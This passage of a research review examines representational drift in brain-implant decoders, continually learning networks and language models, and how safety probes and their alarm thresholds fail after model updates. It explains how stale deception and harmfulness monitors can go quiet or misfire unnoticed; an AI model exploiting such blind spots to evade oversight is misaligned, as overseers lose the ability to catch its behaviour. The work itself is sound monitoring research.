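Realignment has worked less well elsewhere. On T5's handwriting, Degenhart and colleagues' method left 23.0 percent of the words wrong, compared with 23.2 percent with no recalibration at all. Fan and colleagues suspect that handwriting involves too many dimensions to align easily. If they are right, a world model would be even harder to realign, since it presumably involves far more dimensions.

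More flexible methods help for a while. Ma and colleagues compared three on seven sets of monkey recordings, using *R*², the share of the variation in movement that a decoder accounts for. A decoder retrained daily scored about 0.7. One day after the reference day, Procrustes alignment scored 0.11 below daily retraining, while a neural network trained to make new recordings resemble old ones scored 0.02 below. But the losses grew with time for all three. In *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) aligned the activity separately for each target. Across 1,356 pairs of sessions from the same animals, their method averaged an *R*² of 0.37, and on 6.8 percent of the pairs it did worse than always guessing the average movement. It also needs to be given the target of each trial, which is part of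 what a decoder is supposed to infer.

Neither realignment nor learning from inferred targets could correct for large changes in one step. In T5's recordings, both failed once the decoder's weights would have had to turn by about 90 degrees. Wilson and colleagues therefore simulated updating the decoder every day. After 60 days, a simulated user took 9.6 seconds to reach a target with the original decoder and 1.5 seconds with one retrained daily, whether the targets were known or inferred. With a chain of daily realignments, the user took about twice as long as with daily retraining, and on some days couldn't control the cursor.

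A chain of daily rotations fails because its errors add up. If each rotation is off by a random 3 degrees, the total error after 25 days will typically be 15 degrees, and comparing today's signals with yesterday's won't reveal it. Inferred targets do reveal it, because the user watches the cursor and steers it back when it veers off, so its path ends up showing where they wanted to go.

### How reading a world model differs

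Someone interpreting an AI would have some advantages over these engineers. Software can record every unit exactly, without electrodes that can slip. They could also pause a copy of the system and give it the same inputs repeatedly, so recalibrating on known inputs would not have to interrupt the original system's work.

But a decoder's task is far easier than interpreting a learned world model. A decoder estimates two velocities or chooses among about forty speech sounds. Engineers knew these targets before they started, and the targets are still the right ones years later. Byrnes's imagined world model has millions of unlabeled entries and keeps adding more. Recalibration could keep a probe for one entry accurate, but it would not reveal that a new concept had appeared.

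The engineers can also collect labeled examples on request. T5 can try to move right when asked, and the decoder has to recognize that attempt. By contrast, asking a system to form a sincere intention to deceive does not guarantee that it will.

There is also no obvious substitute for the language model that corrected T5's spelling, because people know very little about which thoughts are likely in an unfamiliar machine, whereas they know a great deal about which English sentences are likely. This kind of correction carries a risk even for implants. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that decoders aimed at higher-level features of language may let the language model outweigh the neural evidence. T15 marked one nearly fluent sentence, "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", as incorrect, and only he could tell that it was not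 what he had meant.

He could also rate or correct each sentence on the screen, and he had a strong incentive to do so. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe experiments in which users adapted to a decoder and their neural activity became easier to decode. An AI would have no such incentive to help a probe. If a probe for deception became outdated, its reading might stay low, just as it would if the AI were honest.

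## Drift in artificial networks that keep learning

Most of the doubts about the animal recordings don't arise with artificial networks, because researchers can repeat exactly the same inputs after further training and compare every unit. But the networks they have studied this way are small image classifiers, simulated circuits and agents that play simple grid games, all far simpler than a brain or a commercial language model.

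### Why only some remedies let a code move

Researchers must prevent catastrophic forgetting before they can see drift in a network that learns one task after another, and the method they choose largely determines how much drift they find.

One method is replay, which stores some examples from old tasks and mixes them into later training. Another preserves old outputs. It keeps a copy of the network from before the new task, and trains the current network to go on giving the same answers as the copy. A third, elastic weight consolidation, anchors the weights themselves by adding a penalty to the training objective:

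(*λ*/2) × the sum over all weights of *F* × (*θ* − *θ*\*)²

Here *θ* is a weight's current value, *θ*\* is its value after the old task, *F* estimates how much the old task depends on the weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

The network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how these methods differ. It performs its task whenever *a* × *b* = 1. Suppose learning something else has moved the weights from *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 to *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5. The old examples still produce the right outputs, so neither replay nor output preservation pushes the weights back, although the hidden unit is now twice as active. With *F* = 1 for both weights, the anchoring penalty is (*λ*/2) × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625*λ*. It pulls both weights back toward 1 because it penalizes each change separately, even though the two changes cancel out.

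Van der Veldt and colleagues reason that replay and output preservation allow drift, while weight anchoring opposes it. Replay also lets later layers adjust when an earlier layer's response to an old example changes, much as readouts in the brain may relearn a drifting code. Another method that allows drift restricts new learning to weight changes that don't interfere with old tasks. Freezing the part of a network that learned a task prevents drift there.

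### Old skills, new activity

Si and Qin (2026) tested these expectations in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. For each method, they trained ten networks with a standard image architecture, ResNet-18, on 20 tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell five kinds of object apart. After every task they saved a checkpoint and ran it on the same held-out images from the first task. They also replaced a common component that keeps running averages of its inputs, because those averages would have shifted from task to task and could have been mistaken for drift.

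Without protection, the network learned each new task but quickly lost the earlier ones. Replay, with 300 stored images for each kind of object, retained old tasks best. But even with replay, the network's responses to the same image became steadily less similar as more tasks separated them, at every stage of processing that Si and Qin measured. Later stages changed faster than early ones. Output preservation gave intermediate retention and drift. Strong weight anchoring kept the responses nearly constant, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

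Much of the drift under replay left the geometry of the code roughly intact. Si and Qin measured this with centered kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among a set of images at two checkpoints. It equals 1 if the similarities are the same at both checkpoints, and rotating the whole code doesn't affect it. In the last three of the network's four stages, the alignment was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighboring checkpoints and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Realignment should therefore undo much of the drift, but not all of it. The first stage was an exception, with an alignment of only about 0.64 even between neighboring checkpoints.

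Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network, whose 256 hidden units feed back into one another, on 18 short tasks modeled on laboratory experiments with animals. The tasks included responding toward or away from a stimulus, comparing two stimuli, and remembering a stimulus during a delay. With replay, accuracy was almost always 0.95 or above. The few exceptions were temporary. For example, just after the network learned to respond away from a stimulus, its accuracy dipped on the tasks that required responding toward one.

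Meanwhile, the correlation between the network's activity over a whole trial at two checkpoints fell to 0.59 for the checkpoints furthest apart. Each unit's average activity was the steadiest part of the code, with a correlation of about 0.63, and the time course of a single unit's activity was the least steady, at about 0.43. Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the visual cortex of mice, where timing was steadier than firing rate. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that what stays stable in one network may not stay stable in another.

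These experiments show that a network can keep its old skills even as learning new ones changes its code. They don't show whether the new learning sped up the drift, because Si and Qin had no comparison network that kept practicing only the old tasks. The experiments therefore can't explain why place cells in Elyasaf and colleagues' mice drifted more slowly when the mice also explored somewhere new.

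### The price of a fixed code

If drift makes probes stale, an obvious response is to train the network not to drift. Si and Qin tried this in the image network. After the first task, they recorded the network's activity for a set of images. In the last two stages, they combined replay with a penalty for moving away from that activity. The penalty is the squared distance moved, divided by the average squared length of the original activity and multiplied by a chosen strength. If the activity moved from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the penalty would be (1² + 1²) / (3² + 4²) = 0.08 times that strength.

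As Si and Qin increased the strength of the penalty, drift fell and accuracy on the first task held up, but accuracy on new tasks also fell. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the comparison with weight anchoring, because the networks differed only in how strongly the penalty held the old code in place. But it doesn't show that drift helps learning. Si and Qin point out that the penalty changes the whole training problem and might block useful weight changes for reasons unrelated to drift. Drift could also be an unavoidable consequence of the weight changes that new learning requires, and a better kind of anchoring might reduce accuracy on new tasks less.

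The penalty was also much broader than an interpreter would need. It kept all the activity in two stages fixed for its set of images, whereas a probe works as long as one direction stays fixed. Fixing only a few important directions might have little downside, but Si and Qin did not test this.

They list several other reservations. The comparison isn't a ranking, because they did not match the methods for how well the networks retained old tasks, how well they learned new ones or how far their weights moved. They anchored the weights so strongly that they treat this method as a reference for a frozen code. They could not compare drift under anchoring and output preservation in the recurrent network, because neither method worked reliably enough there. Every network received the tasks in the same order, and the image network did not have to infer which task each input came from.

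A machine that learns for years might need more drift than replay alone produces. Networks that train on many tasks in a row gradually lose their ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. Engineers counter it by resetting some weights toward random values or by adding noise, which resembles the turnover of synapses. Van der Veldt and colleagues expect that combining such methods with replay would keep performance stable while the codes continually change. They regard the drift as a by-product of balancing old knowledge against new learning, and see no obvious way that the drift itself helps preserve old skills.

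### When a feature moves, and when it is lost

An interpreter can follow a feature that has only moved. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) work out when a feature becomes hard or impossible to read. They represent each feature as a vector, *φ*, whose direction shows where the feature lies in activity space and whose length shows how strongly the network represents it. Further training can rotate the vector, stretch it or shrink it, and they call the shrinking "fading".

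Features that point in similar directions interfere with one another. To measure how much of the space a feature has to itself, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity:

*C*ᵢ = (*φ*ᵢ · *φ*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*φ*ᵢ · *φ*ⱼ)²

The dot means multiplying the vectors' matching coordinates and adding the results, and the sum runs over all features, including feature *i* itself. Suppose a layer has two features, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are orthogonal, so the first has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. If the second rotates to (0.5, 0.866), their dot product becomes 0.5, and both capacities fall to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first then fades to (0.5, 0), its dot products with itself and with the second feature are both 0.25, so its capacity falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5. The second feature's capacity rises to 0.94. If the two were still orthogonal, fading would not change either capacity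 unless the first feature disappeared altogether.

A linear readout can be perfect even when a feature's capacity is below 1, although Masip and colleagues write that it requires a capacity of 1. Before the first feature fades, the weights (1, −0.577) return 1 for it and 0 for the second feature, despite the overlap. A perfect readout can become impossible when a layer has more features than dimensions, which interpretability researchers believe is common. With a third feature at (−0.5, 0.866), all three have a capacity of 2/3. The same weights return −1 for the third feature, and the only weights that return 0 for both the second and the third are (0, 0), which also return 0 for the first.

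Realignment can therefore correct a rotation or a change of length if the feature keeps its capacity. It can't restore a feature that has shrunk to nothing, and it can't fully separate features that have become crowded into too few dimensions. Crowding can also do damage that capacity doesn't measure. Interference between features may initially cancel out for a given readout, but learning may rearrange the features so that the interference no longer cancels.

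To find out which features are most at risk, Masip and colleagues analyzed a simplified network in which the features are known in advance. When it trains on a new task, the average change in feature *i* is

−*η* × (Σⱼ *γ*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ − *β*ᵢ) × *w*

where *w* is the new task's readout and *η* is the learning rate. The other quantities are how strongly the readout relies on feature *j* (*γ*ⱼ), how much features *i* and *j* are active together (*s*ᵢⱼ), and how well feature *i* predicts the right answer (*β*ᵢ). A feature that is never active during the new task has *s* = 0 and *β* = 0, so it stays where it is. A feature for grass might be active in many of the new pictures without helping to classify them, so *β* would be 0. If *s* is 0.5 for that feature with itself, *γ* is 0.4 and no other feature matters, each step moves it by −0.2*η* × *w*, away from the readout.

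With a single readout, such a feature can usually survive by moving into the null space. Each added readout leaves fewer safe directions, and in the simulations the features overlapped more and faded as readouts were added. Adding layers also made the damage worse. Even unused features can fade, because many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. A feature for a rare and dangerous situation could fade this way through long disuse, even though it might be the one an interpreter cares about most.

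These simulations packed 80 features into 20 dimensions, and much of the apparent forgetting was only misalignment. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, forgetting in one intermediate case measured 0.26 with the original readouts and 0.12 with newly fitted ones. When successive tasks used the same features in the same way, it still measured 0.21 with the original readouts, but almost 0 with newly fitted ones. The features had only grown longer, so the old readouts overestimated them. A probe with a fixed alarm threshold would give false alarms for the same reason.

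Masip and colleagues then studied a small vision transformer, an image network with an architecture like a language model's. It learned five pairs of object classes in turn, with a separate output layer for each pair and no replay. The researchers used a crosscoder to track features across all five checkpoints, following the five features near the end of the network that were most important for each task. As accuracy on old tasks fell, these features faded, but the overlap between features hardly changed.

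To test whether misalignment had caused the loss of accuracy, Masip and colleagues built new classifiers from the features' current positions, weighting each feature by its original importance. The new classifiers restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped on the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause. The test isn't conclusive, because a classifier built from shrunken vectors doesn't compensate for the shrinkage, and a newly trained one might have recovered more accuracy.

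Overlap seemed to matter more when all ten classes shared one output layer. With separate outputs, two earlier layers gained capacity as the network learned, although previous studies had found early layers stable. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and caution that the features a crosscoder finds are approximations that can vary with how researchers train it.

This network was forgetting, so its changes don't count as drift. Replay would presumably have prevented the worst of them, because a network can't keep performing an old task without the features it needs. But replay protects a feature only if the network needs it for the stored examples, so a system could retain every skill its developers test and still lose a feature that matters only to researchers interpreting the network.

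### Inputs that the network ignores

A network's representations can also drift when it has no new task to learn. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that kept training on the same kind of data after mastering a task. The networks had learned to ignore the part of each input that was irrelevant to the task, but that part still made their responses to the relevant part drift.

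One of these networks receives *n* inputs and learns to represent the *m* directions in which they vary most. An example that contains only relevant variation leaves the trained weights alone, and so does one that contains only irrelevant variation. An example with both disturbs them slightly. As in the network with two weights, whatever learning leaves uncorrected accumulates as a random walk. If the relevant directions all have a variance of 1 and the irrelevant ones a much smaller variance *v*, the rate of drift is approximately

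*D* ≈ (*η*³*v*²/8) × (*m* − 1) × (*n* − *m*)

where *η* is again the learning rate. Doubling the irrelevant variance makes drift four times as fast, and doubling the learning rate makes it eight times as fast. With *m* = 30, increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 80 raises the last two factors from 29 × 20 = 580 to 29 × 50 = 1,450, so drift is 2.5 times as fast even though the network represents no more than before.

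Pashakhanloo found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 inputs. Drift first increased as the network represented more dimensions, because the code could rotate in more directions. It then decreased, and stopped when the network represented all 20 dimensions and so ignored none of them. In contrast, the drift caused by adding random noise directly to the weights keeps increasing with the size of the representation. Experimenters could use this difference to tell the two sources of drift apart.

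The formulas apply to linear networks with small learning rates, but results from a simulated nonlinear network were consistent with them. Its hidden units developed place fields on a ring, and these fields reorganized during further training, faster when the irrelevant inputs were noisier. In another of the networks, some drift would remain without any irrelevant variation, so such variation isn't the only cause.

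Van der Veldt and colleagues cite this work as evidence that learning additional tasks speeds up drift. That claim goes beyond the experiments, because Pashakhanloo mixed the irrelevant inputs with the relevant ones, whereas Elyasaf and colleagues gave their mice irrelevant stimuli in a separate context. The result suggests that a machine's code would drift in a rich environment even if its task stayed the same. Two copies doing the same task could drift at different rates if one worked in a noisier environment.

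### Inside a learned world model

The networks discussed so far classify images, solve laboratory tasks or compress data. An agent that plans with a learned world model is closer to the system Byrnes describes, but very few studies examine the inside of such an agent as it keeps training. The closest is *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), which studies the agent DreamerV3. This agent learns a world model from experience and trains its actor, the part that chooses actions, on sequences that the world model generates. Nijjer trained it on four small grid games in turn, such as unlocking a door or getting past lava, and replayed experience from all of them.

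The actor forgot one game in all three runs, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6. The world model retained the game. Nijjer measured how much more reward the world model predicted for successful moments in that game than for ordinary ones. By the end of training, this difference was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times what it had been just after the agent learned the game. Nijjer then froze the world model and trained the actor to imitate the best of its own imagined attempts, which restored the skill in all three runs without further play.

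Even so, the world model's internal representations had changed. Nijjer ran old situations through the updated world model and tested how strongly the resulting representations still favored the old actions. The margin was −0.25 for the forgotten game, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 for two steadier ones. Nijjer concludes that the parts that predict reward and the end of a game kept up with the changes because they trained alongside the world model, and that a frozen part would deteriorate. Byrnes worries about the same situation when a readout inside an AGI is frozen.

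In the most direct test of a frozen part, Nijjer froze the actor after the first game and went on training the world model on a second. The actor's scores on the first game fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 in three runs. But the experiment had no replay, so the world model was also forgetting the first game, and it is unclear how much of the drop was due to drift. Three runs is also a small sample, and the agent was small, with 17 million parameters in its world model. Nobody appears to have followed the individual features of a world model through continued training, or measured how quickly a probe loses accuracy while the model's knowledge stays intact.

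The evidence is better on what happens when a world model stops learning. Nijjer froze one after the first game, and the agent did not learn the second, though this was a single run that Nijjer ended early. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) reports a milder effect in two puzzle games. Agents with a frozen world model kept up at first but soon stopped improving, while those whose world model kept learning continued to improve. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), agents could score well even though their world models often predicted the game incorrectly when running on their own. Continued updating could help, but did not fully explain this gap. A correct interpretation of such an agent's world model might therefore be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

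A probe on a world model can also fail when nothing has drifted. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models in one room of a simple maze and tested them in the others without changing any weights. Linear probes fitted in the first room did not always work elsewhere. So if a probe fails after a system moves to a new setting, researchers have to retest it on the old inputs before they blame drift.

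The correct labels for a probe can also change as a network learns. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes for an agent's plans at checkpoints taken every million steps during the first fifth of its training. The researchers trained new probes for each checkpoint because the correct label for a square on the board depended on the agent's behavior, which was changing. Labels from an earlier checkpoint would have described the agent's old plans. The agent had no separate world model, but the same difficulty would arise if it had one.

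## What model updates do to fixed probes

A probe fitted to one version of a language model may not work on the next. Several researchers tested this directly in 2026 by training a probe on one version of a model and applying it unchanged to the next. Their results come closest so far to measuring how well an external readout keeps working as a model changes. The models changed in discrete steps, which is a much simpler case than continual learning.

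### Ranking and alarm rates

A probe gives each prompt a score. To use the probe as a monitor, an operator picks a threshold, and any prompt that scores at or above it sets off an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that set off the alarm, and the detection rate is the share of harmful ones that do. Both rates depend on the threshold, unlike the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

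Suppose five harmless prompts score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four harmful ones score 4, 6, 7 and 8. The harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUC is 19/20 = 0.95. If the monitor flags scores of 5 or higher, it flags one of the five harmless prompts and three of the four harmful ones.

Suppose an update raises every score by 3. The order of the scores is the same, so the AUC is still 0.95, but the monitor now flags three of the five harmless prompts. If the update instead lowers every score by 3, the AUC is again 0.95, but the monitor flags no harmless prompts and only one of the four harmful ones.

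An update can produce such a shift simply by adding the same vector to the activity for every prompt, which moves all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

The broadest test of fixed probes is Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether the stakes were high, and whether it was a request the model should refuse or a safe one that resembled it.

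Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the same test prompts through each new version. With six layers and five probes per layer, each trained on a different sample of the data, there were 2,880 combinations. Duan could run 2,520 of them because some compressed versions of Gemma were not available.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. The other seven were fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Duan kept the additional weights separate in three cases and merged them into the originals in three others. The seventh used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to an already quantized model.

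Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and a failure as an AUC below 0.70. Quantization caused big drops in about 1 to 3 percent of cases and no failures. LoRA caused big drops in 43 percent of cases, whether or not Duan merged the weights, and QLoRA in 54 percent. About 14 percent of the probes failed with each kind of fine-tuning. The difference makes sense, since quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs and fine-tuning is meant to change them.

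The share of probes with big drops also varied widely among the four properties. It was 57 percent for personal information, 36 percent for harmfulness, 21 percent for high stakes and 8 percent for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, which the network may represent in a direction along which its activity varies little, and that fine-tuning displaces such directions more easily. This would fit Qin and colleagues' model, in which the least variable part of a code drifts fastest, but Duan did not measure the variance. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information from text. Training on the probed property can't be the whole explanation, though, because fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes comparatively stable.

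Some of the difference may come from AUC itself. Across the four properties, the less accurate the probes were at the start, the more fragile they were. The median starting AUC was 0.85 for personal information and 0.993 for refusal. If scores follow a normal distribution and an update reduces the separation between the two classes by a fifth, the first AUC falls to about 0.80 and the second to 0.975. Only the first fall counts as a big drop, so the refusal probes may have lost more separation than the 8 percent suggests.

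### Moved or vanished

To find out whether the information had disappeared, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. The models still represented the property, but in a direction the old probe no longer matched. Duan calls this representational drift. In the strict sense of the term, most of it is learning rather than drift, because the fine-tuning was meant to change what the models did.

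Retraining requires labeled examples, so Duan also tried realignment, fitting the map with unlabeled prompts. Implant engineers struggle to match moments of activity on different days, but software researchers can run the same prompt through both versions. This requires keeping the old version, or at least a record of its activity.

In a grid of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Typical results were much better. The probes for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of prompts, the map made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing the prompts correctly.

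These figures describe ranking, which may not be enough to judge a probe. In Duan's data, the median fall in AUC for harmfulness was only 0.024, but with the threshold at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the share of harmful prompts that the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

### A threshold that no longer fits

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze the threshold as well as the probe. They trained probes on models with up to 9 billion parameters to detect harmful prompts, and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. Then they replaced each model with a publicly released successor. They studied 16 such updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total.

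The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B, which only continues text, to its chat version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC changed little, from 0.917 to 0.911. The detection rate rose from 40 to 79 percent, so an operator who tested the monitor only on harmful prompts would have thought it had improved. At a layer near the middle of the network, the probe flagged 48 percent of safe but alarming-sounding questions, up from 5 percent before the update.

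The next release of the same chat model had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, and the detection rate fell from 74 to 37 percent. The AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous for someone relying on the monitor, because they may mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. None of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

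A threshold for rare events is sensitive to shifts in the scores because it sits in their thin tail. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1 percent of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the average then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above it, and about 15 percent of harmless prompts exceed it. Real scores don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of harmless scores accounted for most of the change in the flag rate. In 63 cases with preregistered predictions, this simple model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change about 90 percent of the time. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved appreciably, it did so 77 percent of the time.

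They also fine-tuned one model themselves so they could vary the training data. After 25 training steps on examples about safety, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on general instructions. After 100 steps of safety training, it was only about 10 times the target. There was only one training run per dataset, but the results suggest that the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a probe's performance has degraded. A short update on a subject close to what the probe detects may degrade its performance more than a long update on something else.

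### Resetting the threshold

A shifted threshold is simple to repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1 percent of them. They tried this in nine cases, eight of which needed it, and in all nine the false-positive rate on other prompts ended up within 2 percent of its target. The method requires no new labels, only prompts the operator already knows are harmless.

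Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral case, the rate was 40 percent before the update and 35 percent after the reset. The harmless prompts used for the reset also have to resemble those the operator used to set the original threshold, because a different mix will have different scores.

Realignment was less reliable here than Duan's results suggest. Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried two methods on three groups of nine updates. With ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalizes large coefficients, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates. With a Procrustes rotation, it did so in 13. The AUC was fine throughout. This does not contradict Duan, who judged a repair by the AUC it recovered, but an operator who realigned a probe and then checked only its AUC could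 keep using a monitor with the wrong false-positive rate.

Resetting a probe's threshold can't repair a ranking that has deteriorated. Realignment can, but it may leave the scores on a different scale. It therefore seems sensible to realign the probe first if its ranking has deteriorated, and then to reset the threshold whether or not realignment was needed.

It is not settled how often the ranking gets worse. In Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models, the median fall in AUC was about 0.009, a quarter of the fall Duan found for LoRA. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap.

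### Angles instead of directions

Another option is to build a probe that is less sensitive to updates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, pick a few hundred prompts as anchors. They describe every other prompt by the angles between its activity vector and each anchor's, and train the probe on these angles. The angles stay the same if an update rotates all the activity vectors together. After each update, the operator only has to run the anchors, which need no labels, through the new model.

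These probes kept their accuracy through updates better than ordinary ones did. They also transferred between models that different companies had trained separately, keeping on average at least 85 percent of their above-chance AUC. They put into practice the idea that interpreters should read a code's geometry, and they have the same weakness, since geometry can differ too. On one set of trivia questions, the probes scored 0.89 on their original model and 0.73 on others. Bakker and Louizos relied mainly on AUC, so it is unclear whether a fixed threshold would still work after a transfer.

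### From base model to finished model

The changes that affect probes most seem to come at one point in training. The best place to look for this is OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints from during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes several stages of pretraining, which produce a base model. Post-training follows, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning toward the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning.

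*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks the direction of a probe across these stages. The probe detects whether the model represents its situation as a test. Its direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. The cosine between the directions at any two of the later stages was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. But the base model's direction was about 44 degrees away from the later ones in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 34 degrees away in the 32-billion-parameter model.

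Two anonymous manuscripts from October 2026 reached similar conclusions, according to Shire and Kim. *Fighting the drift* carries fixed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and another model, and reports that most of the loss appears after the supervised stage. Realignment recovered much of the loss, but in some cases it left the probe worse than no repair at all, whereas Duan reported no failures. *The base case* reports that ranking survives while thresholds drift, and that thresholds drift less when a developer updates a post-trained model than when they update a base model. In Shire and Kim's own data, the false-positive rate changed by factors of only 0.78 to 1.06 across four steps that came after supervised fine-tuning.

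Newly fitted probes get better while old ones get worse. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes fitted afresh at each stage of OLMo-3 made fewer errors after post-training than before it. During pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model, the error of new probes fell from 0.286 at an early checkpoint to 0.111 in the finished base model. In OLMo 2, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the biggest change at the supervised stage, where probe accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.95 and then leveled off.

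The later training stages may appear stable because they change so little, so they don't necessarily show that models settle down after one large change. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked some models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activity was almost identical to that of their base models (cosine of 0.9998 or higher). A system that kept learning new subjects might keep changing as much as models do in the supervised stage.

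A probe can still rank prompts well after a large rotation in the model's representations. In the main experiment, Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them to two successors of each. These were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

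Based on the cosine of the angle, the probes should have kept 82 to 86 percent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the distilled models, but they kept 88 to 98 percent, perhaps because part of the rotation was in the probe's null space. The size of the angle also had no clear relation to the change in AUC, so Tsatsos considers the angle a poor guide to whether a probe still works. In the distilled models, directions unrelated to safety rotated about as far as the safety directions, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

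The thresholds carried over less well. The probes already flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and they flagged 38 to 68 percent in the distilled models.

### Where the probe reads

A language model computes a separate internal state for each word or part of a word in its prompt, and forms its answer at the last position. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that how well a probe keeps working after a model update depends heavily on which position it reads. Laubrock had six base models and their post-trained versions, including one of OLMo 3 7B, judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock also used probes to make the same distinction from the models' internal states, and measured how well they separated the two kinds of text by *d*′, the distance between the two average scores in units of the scores' spread.

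Laubrock moved probes between the base and final versions. Probes that read the positions of the text lost at most 0.15 on average. At the last position, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Post-training had changed the representation of the text little but had reorganized the representation at the last position.

The models' answers also got worse, by 0.34 on average, although the information they needed was still there. So a probe on the text could have kept working while the model made less use of what the probe detected. Testing the probe alone would not reveal this problem, which also arose with CodeBot's imagined feature for "this could do harm".

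In another of Laubrock's experiments, a direction seems to have changed its meaning. Probes trained on simple statements about cities and countries separated true from false almost perfectly. But in the base version of a model called Apertus, such a probe ranked negated statements the wrong way round (*d*′ = −1.43). It apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the ranking was correct (*d*′ = 3.05). Labeling the direction "true" would have been wrong for the base model and roughly right for the fine-tuned one, and the simple statements would not have revealed the difference.

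### Many small updates

All of these experiments compare a model before and after one update, or at a handful of stages. Continual learning would involve many more updates, and individually harmless changes could add up. Two of the later steps in OLMo 2's post-training each raised the false-positive rate by 5 or 6 percent, far below the doubling that Shire and Kim count as damage. If every update did the same, the rate would double after about 13 updates. It might not double, because two similar steps in another model lowered the rate, and changes in both directions would partly cancel out. Nobody seems to have tracked one fixed probe through hundreds of updates.

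The closest thing to a long run is in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, which follows a branch of OLMo-3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59 to 51 percent, while probes for that information showed no trend. But the probes were refitted, so the result doesn't show how long a fixed probe would have stayed accurate.

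Most of the models are also small. One exception is *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which applies fixed probes to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, though even this model is smaller than the systems developers most want to monitor. The probes mostly kept their accuracy, but the paper warns that their calibration may have shifted, which accuracy and AUC can miss.

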